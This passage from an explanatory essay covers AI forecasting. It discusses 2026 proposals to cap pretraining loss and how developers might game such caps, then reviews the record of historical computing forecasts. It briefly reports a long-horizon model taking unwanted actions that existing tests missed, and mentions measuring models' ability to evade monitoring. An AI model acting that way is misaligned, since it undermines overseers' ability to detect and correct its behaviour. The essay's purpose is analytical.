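- Each admits real risks but fits them into an optimistic story.
- Each implies that companies like the writer's own are essential to a good outcome, without dwelling on the fact that they sell a product.

Barkett argues that two rivals with different cultures had good reasons to sound different, so their shared position in the industry probably explains these similarities better than either man's personality does. Barkett accepts that both men were partly reassuring investors and regulators, as an economist might argue, but thinks the essays also help to create the role of steward of humanity's future, which the two companies then claim.

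The comparison is a plausible reading of two texts, but it can't show what effect they had. Barkett acknowledges that the method doesn't show whether readers believed the essays. It also doesn't show whether any investor spent more because of them. It would have helped to also compare essays by AI scientists who don't run companies, since some of those might make the same rhetorical moves.

Later events both support and complicate Barkett's argument. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which clearly presents the change as destiny. Barkett also argues that such visions make it hard to imagine other futures, including ones where development goes at a different pace. Yet within a year, leaders at both companies were publicly asking for a slower pace. They evidently thought that AGI could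 be inevitable while its timing was still a choice. They also expected companies like theirs to help design the slowdown, which fits the last of Barkett's four moves fairly well.

### Calls for a slower pace

OpenAI had written earlier, in *AI progress and recommendations*, that safety research could inform decisions such as whether the whole field should slow down. It also recommended that leading developers agree on shared safety principles.

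OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model trained to work on tasks for long periods, after the model took unwanted actions of kinds that existing tests had missed. OpenAI then built new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Pausing the use of one model inside one company is much easier than slowing the development of new models.

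On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed "for much longer" (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Alignment here means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*, a commentary on his essay, reports that he expects AI systems to begin improving themselves within a few years, and that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, though it could not solve the problem alone. That autumn, Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to coordinate to slow progress in the most advanced models.

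Pachocki's forecast is a warning, and people who give warnings usually hope to be wrong. If companies believe him and slow down, his forecast becomes less accurate, but he gets what he wanted. The forecast can also encourage a race. Willison (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that the best argument for speed is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. Pachocki took this argument seriously but didn't think it excused recklessness.

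The calls became more urgent in November. METR estimated that AI research at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Kahn reports that the true figure could have been anything from a 30% increase to a tripling. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in the same week, and many researchers concluded that a system capable of it could probably also improve how developers train AI.

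### From a measure to a limit

On 22 November Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve, accepting that it would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. He proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to go past a limit until they met a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One might be a successor to today's practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He didn't know which capabilities would appear as loss fell further.

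He named four problems himself: loss is hard to compare across companies, it doesn't correspond to any particular danger, it doesn't reflect progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

The comparison problem arises because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.75, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. Companies can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. Davidmanheim reports that OpenAI staff quickly said the adjustment was easy and that they had not yet made a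 specific proposal.

Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply. So the proposal at least got a rival to disclose data that companies rarely share. Each company had tested its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not how low they are.

Kaplan thought loss was an excellent research tool but, according to oaoage's summary, saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can change their measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the test. And a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which might be the more dangerous way to make models more capable.

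His examples make the first drawback hard to dismiss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's models differ even more:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

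### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Governments had noticed that certain measures of the money supply moved with the rest of the economy, so they tried to steer the economy by controlling those measures. Banks and their customers then moved money into forms the measures left out. The measures had been informative partly because nobody had much reason to change them.

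AI developers already have a reason to inflate benchmark scores, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make their models look worse. A forecaster who is used to discounting results for exaggeration would then have to correct for understatement instead.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how easily a company could inflate its model's measured loss. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so one Z in the test data makes the model's loss infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that, but a company could use a subtler method. In every hundred tokens, its model could assign a one-in-a-million probability to one that it would otherwise have predicted almost perfectly. Each of those tokens would add 13.8 to the total loss.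 The average would rise by 0.14, so a model with a true loss of 0.70 would score 0.84.

Larsen and his co-authors work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They think competent auditors could catch most tricks like this by reading the training code and data. The auditors could also train a copy of the model further to bring out any hidden ability. Honest changes would be harder to judge. For instance, a company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once, and their next-token loss might rise for that reason alone.

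Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives. That seems right, because a developer who wants a good model normally has to lower its loss, but can raise a benchmark score by training on similar questions. Even if loss is hard to fake, a company can obey the limit completely and put its effort into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects.

Limits on compute raise a similar problem. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Companies could relabel capability research as safety work or product development to avoid the limit. Westover and Sheffield note that a rule counting all of a company's work as capability research would be simple and very hard to evade, but would also limit useful safety research. They allow some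 exceptions and count doubtful cases as capability research, because they consider it worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to restrict work that doesn't.

### How much would a limit slow progress?

Ivanov estimated how much models improve when their loss stays the same. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted

ECI score = *a* − *b* × loss + 6.9 × *t*

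where *t* is the release date in years and *a* and *b* are constants. He measured the loss of each base model before later training, and adjusted it for differences in tokens. The formula fits well, accounting for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, models gained 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at fixed loss was about 52% as fast.

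If this holds for the leading closed models, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. A forecaster would expect a 20-point gain in 1.5 years without a limit and 2.9 years with one. Ivanov's interval gives a range of 2.2 to 4.2 years with the limit.

Ivanov doubts that the estimate transfers neatly, and it could be too low or too high. The companies in his sample were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would move money and researchers to reinforcement learning, which could make progress at fixed loss faster than 52%. But reinforcement learning may work better on a stronger base model, so gains could also run out if the base model stopped improving.

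OpenAI's history suggests that 52% could be too low. The company gained 22 points at almost the same loss when it went from GPT-4o to o3 in less than a year, which is faster than the whole open frontier in Ivanov's data. That gain came with the change to reasoning models, which may not happen again, and Ivanov's sample leaves the change out because it contains only reasoning models. Larsen and his co-authors think today's base models may already be good enough for later training to produce an AI researcher better than any human. If so, a limit on loss would barely delay the event that worries them most.

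The link between loss and capability was also loose before anyone proposed a limit. The trend in OpenAI's loss changed sharply in 2026, but the trends in two capability indexes did not. Researchers at METR suggest that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR calls this a hypothesis and says it has had less review than its usual reports.

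A temporary limit raises a different problem, which Larsen and colleagues call overhang. Researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods during the limit, and companies would have them ready when it ended. Suppose the limit lasts six months, research continues at full speed, and the first large training run afterwards takes three months. A capability that depends on lower loss and was due in month three would then arrive in month nine, six months late. One that was due in month nine would still arrive on time, so a forecaster who added six months to every date would get it wrong. Rivals could also steal the stored-up methods and use them sooner.

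Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal anyway, though they prefer several others. They point out that even a temporary delay gives time for safety work, and that companies might lift the limit gradually or not at all. They would like the proposal much better if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

No company has adopted a limit on loss, so nobody has measured how one would affect these trends. If companies adopt one, forecasters will have to re-estimate the relation between loss and capability from models trained under the limit, because the old figures come from companies with different incentives. It would also help to track some measures that no rule depends on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes three candidates: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the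 company divides its compute. Anthropic expects these measures to change if companies agree to slow down.

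## Who forecast earlier computing better?

Most of today's AI forecasts can't be checked for years, but many older forecasts about computers already can. Computer scientists made some of them by judging how fast the technology was advancing, while sociologists and historians made others by studying the organisations around it. If one group did clearly better, that would be a reason to trust its methods now.

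People on both sides tend to retell old predictions in whatever form came true, so a forecast should count only if it appears in a text written before the outcome. It can then get one score for whether the event happened and another for its timing. The timing score is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait, so a score of 4 means the event took four times as long as predicted. Anything from 0.7 to 1.3 counts as on time, which allows a ten-year forecast to miss by up to three years. It also matters whether the forecast was about capability, use or effects.

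### Simon and Newell's ten years

The most famous failure in AI forecasting began as a banquet speech. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years, which Herbert Simon presented to a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
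- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon and Newell's reasoning at length. Operations researchers had used computers for well-structured problems, which someone can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, but most of an executive's important decisions are not like that. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is searching for words. Simon and Newell believed they had begun to understand how people solve such problems using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing.

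Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had some evidence for their ten-year forecasts. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and their own program found proofs of theorems in logic. Another computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and another played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Simon warned the audience that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. They based the ten-year figure on how fast research was progressing, but nobody had measured that.

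None of the four predictions had come true by November 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the timing score for chess is 4. The score for the theorem depends on how much the computer had to do alone. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem. Counting that proof gives a score of 1.9. In 1996 a program found its own proof of the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, which would give 3.9. If that problem is too obscure to count, the AI proofs of 2026 might be the first to qualify, for a score of 6.9.

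The music prediction is nearly impossible to score. Simon said in the same speech that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting. Most theories in psychology still aren't computer programs, although many psychologists came to describe the mind as processing information.

The chess forecast correctly predicted the event but got the date badly wrong. If computers double in power every two years, they become 32 times more powerful in ten years and about a million times more powerful in forty. A forecaster who knew how much computing power Deep Blue would need could have seen that ten years was too short, but nobody knew that figure in 1957.

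Conversable Economist concludes that leading experts may be too excited by their field's advances to see its difficulties, which seems fair. But the same article also criticises a vaguer prediction in the speech, that machines would handle the full range of human problems in a "visible future". In 2020 the article judged that machines were still a considerable distance from this. The AI proofs of 2026 make the prediction look a good deal better. How accurate an undated prediction looks depends on when someone assesses it.

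Two other computer scientists, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, forecast the same chess result much more accurately. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how, in their 1995 textbook, they plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to predict that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997.

Chess ratings are unusually good data for this purpose, because they come from games against rated opponents and put people and machines on one scale. If a player's rating is *d* points above an opponent's, the expected score per game is

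1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 0.76 points per game on average. The target was therefore a number on the same scale as the trend.

Russell and Norvig also had an easier job, because they were forecasting two years ahead with thirty years of data, while Simon and Newell were forecasting ten years ahead with almost none. By Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors, a ten-year forecast from the same thirty years of data would have a typical error 2.5 times as large as a two-year one, which is still far better than forecasting with no trend at all.

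### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early neural network called the perceptron, inspired some extravagant predictions. After a press event in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. The only date in the report was for a first working machine, which was expected in about a year.

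In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what perceptrons could not do. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a perceptron with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *θ* should answer yes when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *θ* is at least 0.
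- With one input on, the answer must be yes, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each greater than *θ*.
- With both on, the total *w*₁ + *w*₂ is therefore greater than 2*θ*, which is at least *θ*, so the machine answers yes when it should answer no.

No choice of weights avoids this. A network with another layer can solve the problem easily, but in 1969 researchers had no accepted way to train one. Minsky and Papert judged that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile". They offered this as an intuition, without proof. It was a forecast on technical grounds, with no date, and it was wrong. By 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had shown that a method called back-propagation could train networks with several layers to do useful things.

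The sociologist Mikel Olazaran later studied how researchers remembered this episode. In the official history, Minsky and Papert had shown that further progress with neural networks was impossible, so the field had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that this version became official because of the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit rules and symbols. Symbolic AI had its own funding and authorities, and the story helped justify both. The researchers closest to the problem disagreed considerably about what the book had shown. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history.

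Olazaran's account is persuasive and useful to forecasters. If researchers dropped an approach because it lost money and prestige, and not because someone proved it can't work, it is more likely to come back when the money and prestige return. But Olazaran uses the revival as part of his evidence, so his account doesn't count as a prediction of it. To predict the revival, a sociologist would have had to make the argument in the 1970s.

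Even that sociologist would have struggled to name a year. AlexNet, which made neural networks dominant in 2012, had 6,000 times as many parameters as the 1989 design it resembled, or about 12.6 doublings. At one doubling every two years, a network that size would have arrived in 2014. This calculation also relies on hindsight, because nobody in 1989 knew how large the network had to be. Still, it suggests that the social history explains why the approach had few supporters, but that the timing of its success depended heavily on chips.

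### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Symbolic AI had its own boom in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules written down from interviews with specialists. A well-known one, XCON, worked out which components belonged in customers' computer orders and saved its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation, millions of dollars a year.

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers. They were meant to reason with stored knowledge, use many processors at once, and eventually converse with people in ordinary language. The planners set a target of 100 million to one billion logical inferences per second. The project cost about $400 million, and by 1992 its machines had reached roughly the low end of the target. But they couldn't converse as promised, and Japanese companies had little use for them, partly because ordinary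 computers had improved so quickly.

The engineers reached about the speed they had forecast, on schedule, but the larger promises failed. Something similar happened to Simon and Newell. The planners could measure inferences per second, but they could only guess how many a computer would need to hold a conversation.

The project also led some observers to make an institutional forecast, which failed too. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might take over the computer industry. They had some reason to worry, since a government programme had recently helped Japanese companies take most of the market for memory chips. But those companies were improving a product that everyone already knew how to make, and the same kind of coordination didn't help much when nobody knew how to build the product. The warning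 still had effects. The United States and Britain both started large computing programmes, partly in response to Japan's.

Some sociologists forecast the fate of expert systems better. In 1985 Harry Collins and two colleagues argued that specialists know more than they can put into rules, so an expert system would work only if its users supplied the rest. Many companies later found that their systems were brittle and expensive to maintain, and the market shrank at the end of the decade. Collins and his colleagues were right about hand-written rules, but they didn't say when these problems would appear, and their argument applied less well to systems that learn from examples.

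Historians often refer to the slump that followed as the second "AI winter", after one in the mid-1970s. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, distrusts this term for two reasons. First, AI is a bundle of technologies, some of which kept improving while funders lost interest. Second, "winter" implies that the cycle will repeat, which makes the term a forecast based on two cases. Galanos also interviewed 25 British AI specialists, many of whom admitted that they often had to exaggerate a little to get funding, so some of the failed predictions in AI's history may overstate what the forecasters believed.

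### A chip on trial

STS scholars have made few explicit predictions about computing. One of the clearest came in 1987, when Eloína Peláez, James Fleck and Donald MacKenzie told a British workshop that judges might soon have to rule on what counts as a mathematical proof.

They reasoned from how institutions behave. Nobody can test every possible state of a complex computer system, so governments had begun to ask for mathematical proof that designs were correct. In 1986 a British advisory council suggested that such proof should eventually be compulsory wherever a failure could kill more than ten people. But mathematicians' standards of proof have changed over time, and nineteenth-century mathematicians rejected arguments that had satisfied their predecessors. Companies with money at stake were more likely to sue over such disagreements than academics, who can live with them for decades.

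A suitable case was already developing. Researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence had designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses where a fault could kill people. *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) describes it as the first microprocessor on the market whose makers claimed to have proved its design correct. Their proof had to connect four descriptions of the chip, from what each instruction should do to the individual logic gates.

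Avra Cohn of Cambridge University used a theorem-proving program to check the chain. The designers had taken three weeks to prove the first link on paper, while Cohn's proof took six months and more than a million steps. She then tried to prove that a more detailed description also matched the specification, but stopped after seven million steps without finishing. Two American specialists who reviewed the work for NASA concluded that the designers had simulated the chip intensively and checked it informally but had not formally verified it.

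By then VIPER was on sale, but few people were buying it because it was slow and customers preferred chips they knew, even with known faults. According to a press report that Windley (1990) circulated, the first commercial user, an Australian maker of railway signalling, threatened legal action over the claims. In January 1991 Charter Technologies, a small English company that sold software tools for the chip, sued the ministry. Charter alleged, among other things, that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation.

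Charter ran out of money and stopped trading that May. Three weeks later a defence minister told Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about how far VIPER was "proved" (Hansard, 1991). He added that no one had found an error in the design, and that the ministry didn't use the chip in any safety-critical system. Charter went into liquidation before a court could hear the case.

Peláez, Fleck and MacKenzie deserve credit for foreseeing, for the right reasons, an unusual kind of dispute that led to a lawsuit within four years. But they had predicted a ruling, and there wasn't one. MacKenzie later described the prediction in two other ways. In one passage he wrote that the demand for proof would "inevitably" lead to a ruling, which is a stronger claim than the words he quotes from 1987. In another he treated the lawsuit alone as confirming "the prediction of litigation", which is an easier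 test to pass. He was open about the bankruptcy and didn't mislead anyone. Still, a careful scholar's account of his own forecast shifted this much within a chapter, so it is worth checking forecasts against their original text.

The Ministry of Defence, rather than a court, ended up deciding what counted as proof, at least for its suppliers. In April 1991 it issued a standard that distinguished a formal proof, in which every line follows by fixed rules from earlier lines or axioms, from a "rigorous argument" of the kind mathematicians publish. The ministry preferred formal proof. So an institution did have to decide the question, as the sociologists' argument implied.

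In the 1990s, MacKenzie also predicted that once people agreed to use formal proofs, they would fight over the rules of logic inside them, eventually in court. One rule they might dispute was the law of the excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its negation must be true. Some mathematicians reject proofs that depend on it. Three decades later, no court appears to have ruled on such a dispute. Programmers choose whichever logic suits the job, as they already did when he wrote, and companies seem to have found no reason to sue over the choice.

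### The dynamo

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electricity.

Power stations opened in American cities in the early 1880s, but by 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. They didn't reach half until about 1920. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept everything else. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and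 turn off the ones they weren't using. But this often meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to do that while the old one still made money. Manufacturing productivity didn't grow quickly until the 1920s.

David's paper implied that computers would also raise productivity eventually, after companies had reorganised around them. He gave no year and didn't expect computers to follow the dynamo's timetable. American labour productivity grew about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, and almost twice as fast from 1995 to 2004. Economists attribute much of the acceleration to making and using information technology. Growth slowed again after 2004.

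So David was right about the direction. A reader who took the comparison literally, substituting 1990 for 1900, would have expected the improvement around 2010. It came after five years instead of twenty, which gives a timing score of 0.25. Historical analogy was a better guide to why the delay occurred than to how long it would last.

### The scores

| Forecast | Grounds | About | Date given | Result |
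|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Technical | Capability | 1967 | All four missed; chess took four times as long |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Technical | Capability | None | Wrong |
| Fifth Generation planners, 1982 | Technical | Capability and use | 1992 | Speed target roughly met; conversation and commercial use missed |
| Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983 | Mostly institutional | Use | None | Wrong |
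| Collins and colleagues, 1985 | Social | Capability | None | Right about hand-written rules |
| Peláez, Fleck and MacKenzie, 1987 | Social | Use | No year, but soon | Lawsuit within four years, but no ruling |
| David, 1990 | Historical | Effects | None | Right, and sooner than the analogy suggested |

The social forecasts look better, but they were easier to get right. Nobody who made one gave a year, so none could be late. Apart from Collins and his colleagues, nobody used social grounds to forecast what computers would be able to do. Seven forecasts are also far too few to measure anyone's accuracy, and this section includes these seven because people still argue about them.

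### Larger samples

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In a 2002 study, Richard Albright had a panel of judges check the whole list, counting a forecast as correct if the innovation had arrived by 2000. They found fewer than half of the forecasts correct, which is poor for innovations considered very likely. But about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than 50% in the other fields.

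Computing forecasts were only part of the list, so the 80% is fairly uncertain. If it came from 20 forecasts, the standard error would be about nine percentage points, and computing would still clearly lead the other fields. Albright attributed this lead to falling costs and rising performance in computing, which were already visible in 1967 and continued for decades. Other fields had fewer trends like that for Kahn and Wiener to use.

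Carie Mullins and colleagues at the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, found something similar in a larger study for the US Department of Defense in 2012. They collected hundreds of forecasts from government, industry and academic documents and recorded whether each event happened and how far off the date was. In a 2013 paper from the same project, Shannon Fye, Mullins and two co-authors tested nine features of a forecast. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, while asking experts gave the largest share of predicted events that eventually happened.

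Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, though the reason isn't clear from the data. The forecasts were about as likely to underestimate the pace of progress as to overestimate it, which suggests that Simon and Newell's optimism was not typical of technology forecasting.

Mullins's 2018 review sorted thousands of published forecasts by method. Luke Muehlhauser of the foundation Open Philanthropy, who examined this literature in 2019, thought it still offered little evidence about which methods work best over decades. Old forecasts are often too vague to score and rarely include probabilities. Reviewers also seldom compare them with a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change. Without one, a forecaster who is right 80% of the time may look skilled only because the questions were easy.

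Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti's 2018 study avoids part of this problem by covering only military technology. They checked forecasts from the 1990s about 2020 and found them fairly accurate overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were more accurate than those about physical effects, such as weapons and armour. Computing forecasts were therefore more accurate than others in three separate projects, and on questions that Kahn, Wiener and the military writers had chosen for their own purposes.

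### Why AI predictions did worse

Predictions about AI itself don't share this good record. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Many of the dates were still in the future, so they couldn't calculate a success rate and instead looked for signs of expertise in the predictions. Experts disagreed widely with one another, and their dates resembled those of non-experts and of past predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years fits this pattern.

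The same habit could still produce a correct answer. Someone who said "15 to 25 years" in 2012 was predicting 2027 to 2037, which overlaps with the dates that compute-centric models now give for AGI. If AGI arrives then, it will be hard to argue that the forecasters of 2012 knew more than those of 1965, who gave the same interval and were wrong.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the chess forecast succeeded when most other AI forecasts didn't because chess programs had a widely accepted rating. Nobody has a metric for progress towards human-level machine intelligence. This also explains how computing forecasts can be good and AI forecasts bad. People who forecast computing could often extend the trend in a product's price or performance, but those who forecast AI had to guess how much computing intelligence would take, which they couldn't learn from the hardware trend.

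In 1999, Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, relying heavily on the growth of computing power. When Armstrong asked volunteers to assess them, they rated a little over 40% as true or weakly true, while Kurzweil himself put the figure at 86%. That gap is a reason to have someone other than the forecaster score predictions. Many of the predictions were about how people would use computers, such as dictating most of their text, which faster chips alone didn't determine.

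In 2020 Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 15 specialists in forecasting and related fields how to study AI progress. The specialists considered statistical methods more promising than human judgement, but thought judgement could usefully supplement them. One of their highest priorities was checking past forecasts, including those that could so far be checked only in part.

### Memory and missing dates

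Famous cases give a distorted picture of accuracy. Suppose that 40 out of 100 forecasts come true, and that people keep repeating half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. They will remember 30 failures and 4 successes, and conclude that forecasters are right about 12% of the time. Hundreds of articles mention Simon and Newell's speech because it is funny in retrospect, but hardly anyone repeats Kahn and Wiener's successes. Albright's study is valuable because he scored a complete list instead of picking out the memorable items.

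STS forecasts have a different problem, since they give no dates and so can never be proved wrong. If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, anyone who predicts it without a date will probably look wise eventually, because the chance that it has happened is 18% after 10 years, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100.

A good judgement can be almost impossible to score. In 1991, for example, MacKenzie and Boelie Elzen wrote about the engineer Seymour Cray, who had left his own company, Cray Research, to build a faster supercomputer called the Cray-3. Cray Research was preparing a rival machine that could run the software of about 200 installed computers, while only about 25 customers had a machine compatible with the Cray-3. MacKenzie and Elzen thought the odds were against Cray, and added that his authority would grow if he succeeded. In March 1995 his new company sought bankruptcy protection,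 having found no customer for the Cray-3. The two sociologists had understood that buyers now cared about software and support as well as speed, but they didn't say how likely Cray was to fail, or by when.

They could easily have added a number. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If the 1987 workshop paper had given a 70% chance of a court ruling on mathematical proof by 1997, it would have scored 0.7² = 0.49, worse than answering 50%. A 70% chance of a lawsuit by then would have scored 0.3² = 0.09, which is very good. Unless the predicted event is stated precisely, readers can choose whichever score they prefer.

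### What holds up

In both the cases and the larger samples, forecasters did well when they extrapolated from something people had measured for many years to a target on the same scale. Chess ratings in 1995 and many of the computing trends of 1967 met both conditions. Forecasters did badly when they predicted a general ability from a handful of impressive programs, as Simon and Newell did, or conversation from machine speed, as the Fifth Generation planners did.

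By this standard, a forecast of training compute or of scores on an existing benchmark resembles Russell and Norvig's. A forecast of AGI falls partly in each group. It starts from measured trends, which most of the people in Armstrong and Sotala's sample didn't use, but it still requires a guess about where on the scale AGI lies. If growth is steady, a wrong guess moves the date by a limited amount, but this no longer holds if the scale leaves out something that matters, as inferences per second did.

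There is less evidence for social forecasting. David and the Edinburgh sociologists correctly saw that organisations would cause delays or disputes that engineers hadn't planned for, and could explain why. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also reasoned from institutions, in their case a government that had recently succeeded, and were wrong. None of these cases shows anyone predicting the date of a new capability from social causes alone. STS scholars rarely tried, so there is little evidence of how well they could do it.

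## What did sociologists and philosophers say machines could not do?

Few STS scholars tried to predict computers' abilities, but a handful of philosophers and sociologists argued for decades that there were things computers could not do. They named specific abilities and explained why machines lacked them. Their arguments can serve as forecasts because we can check whether machines have since acquired those abilities.

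### Dreyfus on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the idea that thinking consists of following rules. A learner driver may follow a rule such as changing gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and usually can't say how. Dreyfus thought rules were mainly for beginners, and that a programmer who wrote down an expert's rules would therefore miss most of the skill.

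Dreyfus also saw a regress in relying on rules. Someone has to recognise the situations in which a rule applies, and if a second rule does this, a third has to settle when to use the second. He argued that people escape the regress because they have bodies and grow up in a culture, so they already see what matters.

Dreyfus's best-known claim about what machines could not do concerned chess. The sociologist Harry Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls that Dreyfus became notorious for predicting that "no computer would ever beat a grand master at chess". Later accounts may have exaggerated the prediction, since Dreyfus's 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* mostly described how badly the programs of the time played. The computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament in 1988.

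Dreyfus believed that grandmasters take in the whole board at once, while computers can only search possible moves. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking *d* half-moves ahead means examining about 35^*d* positions, which soon becomes impossible. But a program can skip lines that its search has already shown to be worse than others, which at best cuts the number to about 35^(*d*/2). One more half-move then takes about six times as much computing (√35 ≈ 5.9). If computers double in power every two years, a program gains a half-move about every five years. Experiments by the computer scientist Ken Thompson around 1980 suggested that each extra half-move was worth roughly 200 rating points.

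Collins defends Dreyfus by saying that everyone was surprised by how little further ahead a computer had to look to win. By 1995, at least, this no longer surprised Russell and Norvig, who extrapolated the trend in computer chess ratings. Dreyfus was probably right that grandmasters don't search the way a computer does, but he wrongly assumed that a machine would have to play as they do.

In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart doubted that a neural network could generalise as people do unless it had a human-like body, needs and emotions. Language models have no bodies, yet by 2023 they could explain jokes and pick up a new task from one or two examples. So this doubt also proved wrong, at least for work that people do in words.

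### Suchman on plans

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman criticised the common view in AI that intelligent action means making a plan and carrying it out. She gave the example of running rapids in a canoe. A canoeist may plan a route from the bank but has to respond to each current once in the water. The plan is still useful, mainly because it puts the canoe in a good position to respond.

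Suchman worked at Xerox, where she filmed pairs of people struggling with a photocopier that had a computerised help system. The system assumed a plan for each job and tracked the users' progress by detecting a few events, such as a pressed button or a raised cover. It couldn't see or hear the users. If they made a mistake that happened to produce the expected signal, the machine gave them the next instruction, and they might not notice the problem until several steps later.

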